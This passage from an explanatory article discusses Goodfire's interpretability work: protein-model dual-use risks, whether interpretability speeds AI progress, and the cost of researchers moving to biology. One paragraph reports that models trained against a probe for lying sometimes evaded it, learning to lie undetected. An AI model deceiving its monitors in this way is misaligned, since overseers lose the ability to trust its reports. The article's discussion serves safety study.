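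Kendiukhov accepts that biology has dangers of its own, but thinks advances in the field are urgent enough to justify the risk. Balsam says he is "pretty worried" about the dangers. Goodfire's staff have used Silico to build classifiers that detect biological risks in protein models. They have also used it to steer protein generators towards designs that bind better to a target, which could help someone design a drug or a toxin.

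### Whether interpretability speeds up AI

Some critics think interpretability accelerates AI even if nobody extracts an algorithm. They argue that it helps companies fix embarrassing mistakes, and that more reliable products bring in revenue and investment, which pay for more powerful models. Learning how models work may also suggest better ways to train them. Goodfire's reduction in hallucinations, for example, makes a model both more honest and easier to sell.

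How much this matters depends on what else is speeding up AI. NPR mentions a recent assessment of how Anthropic uses AI to develop its models significantly faster. Interpretability would have to speed up AI a good deal to matter by comparison, and nobody seems to have measured how much it does. At least one critic who made the argument in 2025 has since become more hopeful about interpretability. Models in 2026 are so much more powerful that any method that might catch one scheming seems more valuable.

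Balsam suspects that some critics believe Goodfire is secretly working on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. He denies it and points out that the company publishes nearly all its research. This addresses the concern about secrecy, but the published work could still speed up AI development, since every AI developer can use it. Balsam signed a letter calling for international cooperation to slow AI development, and would like to see a pause after perhaps one more generation of models.

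A more specific criticism is that a model trained against a probe for lying may learn to lie in a way that the probe misses. Balsam says that models in Goodfire's experiments sometimes evaded the probe, and that it would be a bad idea to use current techniques this way on the properties most important for alignment. He also thinks that developers will eventually have to shape training somehow, so researchers should study this kind of training rather than forbid it. A protein model would be a fairly safe place to start, because laboratory measurements could show whether training had changed a property or only hidden it from the probe.

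### The cost of losing researchers

The main reason to worry about researchers leaving language models is that time may be short. Amodei bet that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems in advanced AI within five to ten years, but thought that extremely powerful systems could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. He wanted many more people in the field. On that view, a skilled researcher who switches to proteins leaves when the field is short of both people and time.

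How many people language model research loses to scientific models depends on what those people would have done otherwise. Suppose 100 people interpret scientific models, and 80 of them are biologists who would never have studied language models. At most 20 have been diverted. If 5 of the biologists later move to language models, the net loss is at most 15. Nobody appears to have made such a count, and the known cases are too few to estimate one. A company that grows because of its scientific work can also hire more people for language models, which would offset some of the loss.

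AI agents may make the number of researchers less important. Balsam says Silico's subscription covers roughly five to ten autonomous experiments a week, and he wants researchers to do in days what used to take months. But he expects skilled people to keep getting more out of agents than others do. If he is right, losing a few of the best researchers to biology would do harm out of proportion to their number.

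Critics who doubt that interpretability can solve alignment care less about which models these researchers study. They would rather see more of the money and talent go into alignment theory or efforts to negotiate a pause.
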